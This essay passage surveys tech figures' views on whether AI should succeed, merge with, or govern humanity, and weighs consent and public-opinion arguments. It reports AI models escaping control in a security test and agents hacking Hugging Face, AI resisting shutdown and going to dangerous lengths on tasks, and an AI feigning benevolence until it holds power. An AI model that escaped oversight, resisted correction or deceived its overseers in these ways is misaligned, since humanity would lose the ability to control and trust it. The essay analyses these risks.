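Sutton predicts succession, welcomes it and recommends preparing for it rather than resisting. He shares the e/acc founders' distrust of central control and their habit of taking a cosmic perspective. Unlike them, he doesn't base his case on thermodynamics. He is also much less interested in speed, and his belief that succession is coming anyway gives him no particular reason to hurry.

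### Druggan's departure from xAI

Michael Druggan, a mathematician who worked at Musk's AI company xAI, wrote on X in the summer of 2025 that he would consider a true artificial superintelligence a "worthy successor to humanity", the phrase that Faggella uses. He didn't want it to serve human interests. He hoped it would like humans and give them a nice future, but if it decided that the best use of their atoms was to make computing material, he would accept that. When another user said he would like his child to live, Druggan called this selfish.

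The exchange spread widely, and Druggan soon left xAI. Musk gave the reason as "philosophical disagreements".

Druggan also wrote that he didn't want humans to go extinct and quite liked being alive. He argued that a future AI might have 10¹⁰⁰ times the moral significance of a human, in which case it would be extremely selfish to prevent it from existing, even to protect the people he loved most. With a number that large, the argument justifies almost anything. Suppose that killing all eight billion people had only a one in 10⁸⁰ chance of bringing such an AI into existence. The expected gain would still equal 10²⁰ human lives, more than ten billion times the loss. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging, because a stranger could use it to persuade you to hand over your wallet by promising a big enough reward. Most take this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

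Druggan has said he would accept human extinction, while Verdon tends to avoid the question. Druggan does not predict extinction, but he wants people to build the kind of AI that would be free to cause it. He differs from the e/acc founders mainly over alignment, because he rejects the goal of making a superintelligence serve human interests.

### Musk's changing position

Musk's position is harder to state because it has changed a lot since 2014, and his statements sometimes conflict even within a month. Ginevra Davis's Arena Magazine essay *The Silicon Man* begins with his tweet from 3 August 2014, in which he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but said that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main program and then goes idle, though the computer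 doesn't necessarily delete it.

Davis traces the worry to a 2012 meeting between Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Musk said that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if disaster struck the Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people to Mars, and Musk had no answer.

In April 2025 he repeated that humanity increasingly appeared to be a bootloader, this time without the words "hope" or "unfortunately". Davis thinks he had given up after years of trying to reconcile superintelligence with the human future he wanted, but she also detects awe at a process in which humans play a small and essential part. She may be reading a lot into one sentence, since he could have still felt regret without expressing it.

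By July 2026 Elon Musk sounded resigned. In an interview with The Economist, as summarized by SmokingJoe on the forum Free Republic (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026), he predicted that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and doubted that humans will be in control in ten. He called AI's momentum inexorable and said that people should reduce the risks while enjoying the progress. He recorded the interview a day before OpenAI revealed that some of its models had escaped human control during a security test and hacked a start-up (The News International, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis*, 2026).

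On 5 October Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) collected some of the reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and wrote that the "richest man in the world is ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought that his "endgame" was finally clear.

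Torres counts Dean Ball of OpenAI among those who took the post this way, but Ball's own post was a question. He wrote that within about a week Musk had claimed we are building a successor species and had suggested that AI models have moral patienthood, meaning that their interests count morally. He then asked two of Musk's allies, Andreessen and the commentator Brian Chau, whether they believed Musk was right. The two claims are also distinct, because someone can think that an AI's interests matter without wanting it to succeed humans.

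IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) was milder, reporting that Musk had recast an old warning while keeping his concerns about safety. Musk's wording allows this reading. In software, a success condition is a test of whether a program has done its job, so Musk could have meant that *if* humanity is a bootloader, this is the best outcome. He didn't write that people should disappear afterwards, and SpaceX might carry both humans and machines to the stars.

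Marcus and Miller have a point, however. In 2014 Musk thought being a bootloader would be a misfortune. In 2026 he described how a bootloader could succeed, and his description didn't include people. Anyone who regards human survival as essential would expect a definition of success to include it.

Musk seemed to take a softer line in an interview with Isaacson, his biographer, released on 20 October, two weeks after the post. The interview was an episode of Isaacson's podcast, The Builders. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) reports that Isaacson started the podcast partly to press the people building AI on its dangers. According to ifeng's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), they recorded the episode on 6 August, two months before the post. It is therefore evidence of what Musk thought beforehand and can't be a retraction or a reply to his critics.

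In the conversation, which TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈* translates into Chinese, Musk said that AI might threaten humanity's existence but that he couldn't stop it. He said he could only watch or take part, and that taking part was more interesting and might let him steer it. He doubted that people could give orders to something a million times more intelligent. He thought it probably wouldn't care about people and would leave them alone, as humans leave chimpanzees alone in the jungle. He said that emotionally he would like humans to stay in control.

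The comparison with chimpanzees isn't very comforting. Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them for meat and clear their forests for land, though few of those people have anything against chimpanzees.

Musk hopes AI will be curious. He told Isaacson that a curious AI would want to help humanity and see what becomes of it, because a universe with humans on many planets is more interesting than one without them. But a curious AI would not necessarily be kind, just as biologists find mice interesting but few mice benefit from that interest. It might also need only a few thousand people, or a simulation, to learn what it wanted.

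His clearest statement came in the Tablet interview in December. In Huxiu's translation, he says he doesn't think humans should bow out, which is the opposite of Moravec's advice. He expects machine intelligence to exceed biological intelligence millions of times over or more, and thinks even trillions of people couldn't keep up. His arithmetic is sound, because if machines had a million times the combined intelligence of everyone alive today, eight trillion people would still supply only about a thousandth of the total.

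Musk still gave a practical reason to keep humans around as a safety backstop. Nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, while people have proved that they can survive on Earth. This is a weak basis for survival, since a backup loses its value once the main system proves reliable. But Musk also says that he is on the human team, and he suggests that people who think the Earth would be better off without humans start with themselves.

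Musk doesn't really argue for that loyalty. InfoVaticana's *Elon Musk* (2026), a Catholic site's account of the same interview, reports that the interviewer asked why anyone should value human consciousness above an advanced AI's if humans aren't made in God's image. Musk said there was a good chance that they are, then talked about Tesla's humanoid robot and how useful hands are. Williams would have said that Musk didn't owe the interviewer an argument, because loyalty to one's own species needs no further foundation. But without an argument, Musk has little to say to someone like Page, who doesn't feel that loyalty.

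In his 2026 statements, Musk predicts that humans will lose control and largely accepts it, but he doesn't recommend that they die out. Torres treats disempowerment and replacement as different outcomes, and Musk's interviews fit disempowerment much better, however one interprets the October post. Like e/acc's founders, he believes that nobody can stop AI and wants to spread consciousness through space. Unlike Verdon, he has estimated the risk of catastrophe, earlier putting it at 10 to 20 per cent, and he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. He also wants rival laboratories to test one another's models for a week or two before release.

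Musk told Tablet that the future he likes best is that of the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run it, and billions of people live there in comfort, doing more or less as they please without needing to work. They have no real power over the Minds, so their safety depends on the Minds continuing to like them. Musk would have to build machines with that lasting goodwill, which Banks could simply write into his characters.

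## AI figures who want humanity to continue, and what they mean by it

Most leaders of AI companies say they want humanity to continue, but they mean different things by it. Some want people to stay in control. Others would accept a merger with machines, much longer lives in altered bodies, or a pleasant existence under AI rule. Whether life in Banks's Culture would count as success for humanity depends on what one thinks humanity should keep.

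### Suleyman and human control

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, comes closest to pure human primacy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that "humans matter more than AI" and that he wanted humanity to stay "at the top of the food chain". He uses "humanist superintelligence" to mean systems that far exceed people in particular fields, such as medicine or energy research, but have little freedom to act on their own. His example is a Microsoft diagnostic system that solved 85 per cent of a medical journal's hardest cases, while doctors managed about 20 per cent. Such a system could save many lives without being given any wider goals.

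Suleyman calls technology the greatest engine of human progress and wants much more of it, but he puts avoiding harm ahead of accelerating. He told Semafor that "we cannot just accelerate at all costs" and said that doing so would be "a crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

In September 2026 Microsoft turned these ideas into a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. The last rule exists because AI systems sometimes go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Microsoft invited public comment for six weeks and plans to train later models on the result.

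The ability to switch an AI off gives people only limited control. A supervisor who spends ten minutes on each decision can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If the AI makes a million decisions a day, she sees about one in 20,000. She can still stop the system, but she may not know that she should, and stopping it does more damage once hospitals and power grids depend on it. Suleyman's preference for specialised systems helps, because they are easier to check than a general-purpose AI ruler would be. Doctors, for example, can compare a diagnostic system's record with what happened to the patients.

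The accelerationists' argument from competition also applies to his plan, because Microsoft's restraint will limit only Microsoft's models unless the laboratories coordinate. He admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer for how to contain them. After roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, he called it "a warning shot" and said that the laboratories should coordinate.

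The draft code also asserts that Microsoft's AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. In its equivalent document, Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain about this, which fits the evidence better. In a LessWrong discussion of Suleyman's essay, also titled *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, one reader feared that "humans matter more than AI" would become an excuse for ignoring digital minds. Suleyman doesn't need to claim that AI isn't conscious, because people can insist on governing themselves without denying that others have feelings, as countries do with their neighbours.

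### Buterin and the order of inventions

Vitalik Buterin set out d/acc in his essay "My Techno-Optimism" in November 2023, a few weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin agrees with e/acc's founders that delaying technology usually causes deaths, but he thinks its direction matters as much as its speed. He wants builders to speed up inventions that make it easier to protect people, so that these arrive before inventions that make it easier to attack them.

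Clean indoor air is a good example. Suppose each person who catches a virus infects 1.8 others, so an outbreak grows. If better ventilation and filters halve transmission, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. Nobody has to be locked in at home, and no authority has to identify who released the virus. Buterin also lists vaccines, software that programmers can prove free of certain flaws, and tools that help people judge what they see online. He compares a world with good defences to Switzerland, whose mountains have made it hard to conquer and easier to govern locally.

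Vitalik Buterin calls d/acc a more selective and intentional subspecies of e/acc, but he rejects the e/acc founders' indifference about who inherits the future. He thinks AI could become the planet's new apex species, and that an AI that turned against people might leave no survivors, even on Mars. He wants people to keep real agency rather than become pets.

Verdon's distrust of central planning suggests the objection that nobody can reliably sort inventions into attack and defence in advance. AI is especially hard to sort. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, described AI systems finding critical security flaws in the internet's core infrastructure so that engineers could repair them before criminals attacked. The same ability would be just as useful to the criminals. For such a technology, "defence first" must mean that defenders get the model first, and the benefit lasts only until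 somebody else builds or steals one.

In a follow-up in January 2025, Buterin conceded that faster defence might not be enough if superintelligence came soon. He suggested that large AI chips could require weekly authorisation from international bodies, so that governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. This emergency limit makes d/acc safer for biological humans but much less accelerationist.

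### Altman's merger

Buterin also thinks that closer links between brains and computers might help people keep up with AI. Sam Altman put far more weight on this idea in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge". He argued that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will come into conflict. So he wanted people and AIs to become one team, and called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he wrote, humanity might be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade into an evolutionary side branch.

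Altman used "merge" very broadly. It might mean electrodes in the brain or merely a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun with phones and social media. Such a broad prediction is easy to fulfil, but it is hard to see how this kind of merge would protect people. Someone who loves a chatbot has no more power than before over the chatbot or the company behind it. Electrodes might make people more capable, but if only some people have them, the conflict Altman feared could break out between those people and everyone else.

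His premise about conflict is also doubtful because it assumes that AIs will want to dominate, which alignment researchers, including those at his own company, are trying to prevent. People won't need to merge for safety if the researchers succeed, and it's unclear why a hostile AI would agree to merge if they fail.

Altman does seem attracted to the more radical versions for himself. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and by 2018 he had joined the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains for uploading. His later public statements put more stress on choice. In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) he wrote that some people would probably decide to "plug in", while the most important parts of life might not change much. OpenAI has since invested in Merge Labs, a company he co-founded to connect brains with computers. In November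 2026 he said, "I want people to have the agency over the future" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). He doesn't withdraw the 2017 argument in any of these statements. A merger that people may decline is compatible with coexistence, but it isn't really optional if they need it to survive.

### Thiel's hesitation

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, gave the most discussed answer to whether humanity should survive. In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reproduces the exchange. Thiel began with "Uh", said he didn't know, and added that the question contained many implicit questions. When Douthat asked again, "Should the human race survive?", Thiel said yes.

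He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, and complained that existing ways of altering the body didn't go far enough. He hopes for a transformed and immortal human being. But when uploading came up, he said, "I'd rather have my body", and that he didn't want a computer program that merely simulated him.

Many people took his hesitation as a confession. A kinder explanation is that Douthat had just been talking about successor species and mergers, and a man who wants people to change almost everything about themselves may wonder whether the result counts as the human race. Still, someone firmly attached to humanity would probably have said yes first and raised the complications afterwards. He does prefer to keep his own body, unlike Verdon, who would upload himself if it worked.

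Torres thinks Thiel is right to be wary of uploading. If a technician can copy your mind into a computer once, she can do it twice, and you can't be both copies, because one could be in France while the other was in China. Torres concludes that neither copy is you, and quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci's description of uploading as a "technologically sophisticated" form of suicide. The philosopher Derek Parfit's well-known reply to arguments of this kind was that even if neither copy is strictly you, what matters in survival is that someone carries on your memories, character and plans, and that two people can do this as well as one.

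Philosophers haven't settled whether people survive being uploaded. A world of uploads would contain the survivors of the human race if Parfit is right, but only copies of people who had died if Pigliucci is. Even in the second case, the copies would sincerely report that the procedure had gone well.

### Amodei on longer lives

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January 2026. He compares humanity to a teenager who has gained great power before the maturity to use it. Most of the essay is about how people might survive this period without losing control of AI, suffering an attack with AI-designed weapons or falling under a dictatorship. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

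He discusses changes in human biology only near the end, among the side effects of very fast progress. If AI compresses a century of medical research into a few years, he writes, people may live much longer and may also be able to raise their intelligence or "radically modify human biology". He hopes such changes will be good, but worries that efforts to make people smarter might make them unstable or hungry for power. He adds that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but carry risks he finds disquieting.

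In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) quotes these lines as evidence that Amodei wants posthumans, and says that Amodei regards the risks as obstacles on the way to transcendence, "the ultimate end-goal". That explanation is Torres's own. Amodei presents uploads as a possibility that worries him. Wanting people to live longer is also poor evidence of wanting to replace them. By Suleyman's figures, life expectancy has risen from 30 to 75 in the past 250 years, and people are still considered the same species.

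### Survival without control

The liveliest argument in late 2026 was about handoverism, the view that humanity will or should choose to give AI control of its future. In the future under debate, people survive and AI governs. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) brought the word to a wider audience. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier. An employee of a leading AI company told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. She estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of this view, as does a larger share of those in core jobs inside them. She bases these estimates on impressions from conversations, not a survey.

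Scott Alexander has defended a version of handoverism. As Parekh (2026) explains in *'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, Alexander distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AIs should rule even at people's expense. Handoverists put human interests first and think that well-aligned AIs might serve them better than human rulers do. Alexander describes five arrangements, from "Kemalist AI" to "God". Teslo thinks he favours the last, in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

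His argument is stronger than it first sounds. Human governments start wars and neglect the poor, and if a being really were wiser and kinder than any parliament, keeping parliament in charge would lead to avoidable deaths. Patients let surgeons operate without guiding their hands, but they can also leave the hospital or look up how the surgeon's previous patients fared. The first superintelligent ruler would have no comparable record. An AI that wanted power would also have every reason to behave well until it had it, so Teslo is right to ask how people could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent.

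If people give an AI authority that they can later vote to withdraw, they are delegating, as a family does when it appoints a trustee. This preserves much of what believers in human primacy care about, as long as the power to withdraw is real. Giving an AI authority that nobody can withdraw is closer to abdication, and preserves only people's lives and comforts.

#### Plan A

The most detailed proposal that ends in something like a handover comes from a group trying to slow AI down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called "Plan A". The group's *AI 2040* describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing, but they agree to delay it until 2040.

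In the plan described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, inspectors verify an agreement, and researchers use the extra decade to solve alignment, spread AI's power widely and keep the process reversible. Only people who expect superintelligence very soon would consider this a slowdown. The economic growth rate still roughly doubles every year, so a rate of 3 per cent would reach about 96 per cent in five years. By the mid-2030s, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work in this scenario.

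Accelerationists would object that ten years of delay means ten years of preventable deaths. About 60 million people die each year. On the very generous assumption that a superintelligence built in 2030 would prevent every death from then on, waiting until 2040 would result in about 600 million deaths. An AI catastrophe that killed all 8.3 billion people would kill almost 14 times as many, so the delay would be worth it for people now alive if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about seven percentage points. According to Teslo, many people in San Francisco put that chance at 10 per cent or higher. Verdon refuses to give a probability, so he cannot show that the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevents.

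Plan A does much less to keep people in control after 2040. One of the scenario's creators wrote in an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040* that by the epilogue "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs", though he granted that making them wise enough for this might be very hard. Torres interprets the plan as giving all power to "virtuous" machines. Alexander, who helped present it, thinks a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would either keep humanity from ever maturing or lead to its early extinction. Someone who wants people to govern themselves permanently could therefore support Plan A's first decade but oppose how it ends.

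#### Governing and doing tasks

Several leaders of AI companies have rejected the idea of handing society over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Dean Ball of OpenAI lectured against what he calls the silent consensus that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people in the industry agree that this is inevitable without agreeing that it is good.

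Mills reported on 25 November that many of Anthropic's staff accepted some form of handover to AI and that rivals associated this view with Amodei. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he distinguished letting AI govern, which he called "a terrible idea", from letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, on which his view is "mixed". He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political advantage, and Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans.

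Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders of Anthropic. Mills lists several of Amodei's earlier remarks. Amodei has said that society will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that AIs may come to lead research teams and give orders to the humans in them. In a 2024 essay he imagined, as one possible future, an economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. He has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. The remarks about safety and research fit his distinction between tasks and governing. The remark about resources is harder to reconcile with that distinction, because deciding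 who gets what is a large part of governing.

The distinction will be hard to maintain. Assessing a tax return, drafting a regulation and choosing which crimes the police investigate first are all tasks. If AIs do all of them, elected politicians may still sign the laws while knowing little about the alternatives. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen this way, without anybody deciding to hand over power.

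Rejecting handover is also easier than proposing an alternative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, knows of only one alternative that is less bad, which is not building superintelligence. He doubts that handover's opponents at the AI companies have much of a plan. Boaz Barak of OpenAI does sketch one, in which trustworthy AIs watch over the others and stay ahead of any that misbehave. It would require limiting how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to do that. Suleyman's specialised systems might be another alternative, but only if no competitor builds a general system.

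The journalist Kelsey Piper is unhappy with these futures even when they succeed. She describes forecasts in which the economy grows a hundredfold or more, yet most people have little to look forward to. Hanania (2026), in *Humans Were Never in Control*, says she is demanding the impossible. His title is true of individuals, since hardly anyone steers history, but people as a group have had leverage over rulers who needed them, and handing control to AI would end that leverage.

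### Torres and the charge of replacement

Torres thinks most of these differences are superficial. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform the world, cosmists want intelligence to spread through space, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.) Torres now uses the label for what they consider the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley, and argues that this worldview is closely tied to a wish for human extinction.

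According to Torres, AI successionists want to build new machines that displace people. Altman and others reject that because they want posthumans who are transformed versions of people, perhaps themselves. Biological humans disappear either way, so Torres describes the disagreement as one about which type of "pro-extinctionism" is best. Torres also finds it totally implausible that posthumans would coexist with ordinary humans. Posthumans would run the world, Torres argues, and wouldn't keep ordinary humans around for more than a brief moment, because ordinary humans would take up resources and be useless to them.

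#### Would posthumans rule?

Torres's first premise is plausible for minds that are vastly more capable than ours and want power, but much less plausible for posthumans in general. Bostrom counts someone as posthuman if even one of their capacities, such as how long they stay healthy, is far beyond what any present human could reach. A woman who stays healthy until she is 200 would qualify, and she might have no interest in politics. Amodei mentions modest enhancements like hers, and Torres moves from those to rulers with "Jupiter-sized minds".

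Whether enhanced people would form a ruling class depends largely on how widely the enhancements spread. If only billionaires could afford greater intelligence, a ruling class would seem likely. If most people could have it, those who declined might be like the Amish, who live with old technology in a country that others run. The Amish have kept their land and are growing in number, although they depend on their neighbours' laws.

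#### Would humans be useless?

The premise that Torres's opponents will find hardest to deny is that unenhanced people might be worth very little to a posthuman civilisation in purely economic terms. In Restrepo's model, people still have some work after AGI, but their share of income is close to zero.

But "useless" leaves out everything people value for its own sake. A retired father may contribute nothing to his daughter's career, but she doesn't usually conclude that he is in the way. The premise therefore implies human extinction only when combined with the claim that useless beings don't survive.

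#### Would anyone keep them?

People already look after many beings that are of no practical use to them. They feed elderly cats, care for relatives who will never work, and protect about a sixth of the world's land for nature. A civilisation that used the Sun's whole output would also need only a tiny fraction of it to keep humans alive, equivalent to a household with an income of $50,000 spending a few billionths of a dollar a year.

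Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay that an AI wouldn't spare humanity merely because doing so would take few of its resources. The Earth intercepts less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, one of the richest people in the world, was about $77, and Arnault wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it. He would have to care about the stranger. People do care about wildlife, but the results are only moderately encouraging. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that wild animals make up about 4 per cent of the mass of all mammals, and people and their livestock make up the rest. Few large mammals have vanished entirely in recent centuries, but most live in much smaller numbers on the land that people didn't want.

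That record contradicts Torres's "brief moment", but it supports a milder version of the worry. The risk to humans would also accumulate over time. If posthumans had a 1 per cent chance each century of deciding to get rid of humans, humans would probably last several thousand years, but their chance of surviving 10,000 years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. People who could defend themselves or hold their rulers to an agreement would be in less danger than people who relied on their rulers' lasting affection.

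#### The reply of those Torres describes

Alexander would reply that an aligned AI keeps people because it cares about them, whether or not they are useful. If its makers succeeded in building such an AI, Torres's last premise would be false, and if they failed, handoverists would agree that nobody should hand over anything. This is a good reply to the charge of wanting extinction, but it is less reassuring, because it assumes that people can tell whether an AI is aligned before they give up control.

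Believers in a merger need a different argument, since nobody would design enhanced people to be kind. They can point out that the first posthumans would have unenhanced parents, friends and children. Affection for them could protect ordinary people for a few generations, but after that, protection would have to come more from laws.

Thiel and Altman can also deny that transformation is extinction. If Thiel lived for a thousand years in a rebuilt body, as he wishes to, few people would call that extinction. Torres uses "survival" to mean that the present biological species continues, while Thiel and Altman use it to mean that people and their descendants do. Torres has a point that "humanity should survive" can hide this difference, and listeners who picture their own grandchildren may be agreeing to something they would reject. But a person who expects to be among the survivors doesn't favour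 extinction in the ordinary sense.

Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out, but infers extinction from what posthumans would do. Critics of e/acc similarly described its aim as an outcome that most of its supporters don't expect. Torres also cites Yudkowsky, who once wondered aloud whether people were "kind of too sad in some ways". That remark suggests he isn't attached to human nature exactly as it is, but he has long warned against building superintelligence. The TESCREAL label groups him with people who are hurrying to build it, so the label is a better guide to the history of these ideas than to whether a particular person wants humans to survive.

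Suleyman doesn't fit Torres's scheme, since he wants AI to stay subordinate and shows no interest in creating posthumans. Buterin fits it only in part, because he welcomes closer links with computers as a way for people to keep their agency. Torres's argument is most damaging to those who expect ordinary humans to survive alongside far more powerful beings but haven't said what would protect those humans. That includes Altman, who proposed that humans merge with AI to prevent conflict between two species but never explained what would happen to people who didn't merge.

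## Consent, public opinion and the charge of self-interest

In 2016, Altman told The New Yorker about a plan to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. In a remark that Torres quotes, he said that if he weren't involved himself, he would want to know why the people at the AI companies "get to decide what happens to me". OpenAI has not held elections for such a board.

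His question is a problem for e/acc even if its founders are right about everything else. A surgeon who correctly believes an operation would help still needs the patient's permission. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, similarly complains that technology leaders' beliefs about humanity's ultimate future are shaping AI behind closed doors.

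People do impose risks on one another without asking. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians, and we accept this partly because the danger is small and partly because voters can change the traffic laws. Britain's safety regulator treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. If building superintelligence carried a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone within a year, the risk would be 100 times that limit. Verdon's refusal to give a probability doesn't help his case, since a company wouldn't get permission to build a chemical plant next to a school by saying that accidents are too chaotic to predict.

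In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton said that biological extinction is "not the point", because the light of humanity "can go on without meat humans". Asked about Sutton and Page, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, replied that what they want is "playing dice with humanity's future". He thinks it should be a crime to try to build AI systems that could overpower people and that have their own self-interest by design. Such a law would rule out the independent superintelligence Druggan hoped for, but it would not stop Verdon from uploading himself, as he wishes to do. The consent objection is similarly limited, because a woman who replaces her own neurons with artificial parts doesn't need a stranger's permission.

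### Markets, vetoes and the cost of delay

The consent people give when they buy something, which accelerationists can cite in their defence, covers only the customer and the product. It is real consent, and often well informed, since customers soon find out whether a product works. But a man who has never used a chatbot would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else, and there is nothing he can buy to avoid it. Buying today's AI also doesn't mean consenting to superintelligence. In polling by Public First, 23 per cent of Americans thought that trying to create superintelligence was a good idea, and 44 per cent said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying, so any of them who had bought AI subscriptions can't have been endorsing that goal.

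Another reply is that no one can hold a veto over progress. If each of us could forbid whatever might harm us, nobody would have built a railway. A ban on AI would also affect people who hadn't agreed to it, such as patients hoping for a cure. So it is unreasonable to demand everyone's permission, whether for building superintelligence or for stopping it. But this argument against individual vetoes doesn't apply to a majority vote, or to a safety law that a later parliament can repeal. The harder problem is that even a perfectly democratic decision in Washington would leave out nearly everyone at risk, since Americans make up only about 4 per cent of humanity. This is a good argument for international agreements.

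Asking people's permission would be pointless if nobody could slow AI down, but most people don't seem to be that fatalistic. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 92 per cent of the 185 Americans surveyed said humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly.

Andreessen's manifesto gives the most emotional reply, claiming that slowing AI will cause deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". *Effective obfuscation*, an essay by the technology critic Molly White in Citation Needed, objects that this makes anyone who wants guardrails "no better than murderers". Andreessen is right that delay can kill, and people who die waiting for a cure didn't consent to the wait. But while dying people may accept a dangerous treatment for themselves, accelerating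 AI could also endanger people who haven't agreed to the risk.

### How bad people think extinction would be

No large published survey seems to have asked the public or AI researchers whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Surveys of researchers mostly ask for forecasts, which don't show whether a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent would object to it.

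*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, and concludes that Americans don't find these visions desirable. That doesn't quite show that they reject succession, because they might instead dislike a future in which everyone survives on welfare payments. Faggella knows that his own view is unpopular. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, when Carson told Faggella's symposium that AI should remain a tool, Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

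The evidence on how people judge extinction in general is better. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said it would. They then used one of Parfit's thought experiments to test whether people think extinction is *uniquely* bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, and those who did then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

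With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore find the first step worse, while someone who cares mostly about humanity's future should find the second worse, because it leaves no one to rebuild.

Different groups of participants read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness if it survived. The table shows the percentage of participants who found the final step to extinction worse.

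| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras die | 44 | 35 | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47 | 29 | not asked | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | not asked | not asked |
| People die, but survivors would reach utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

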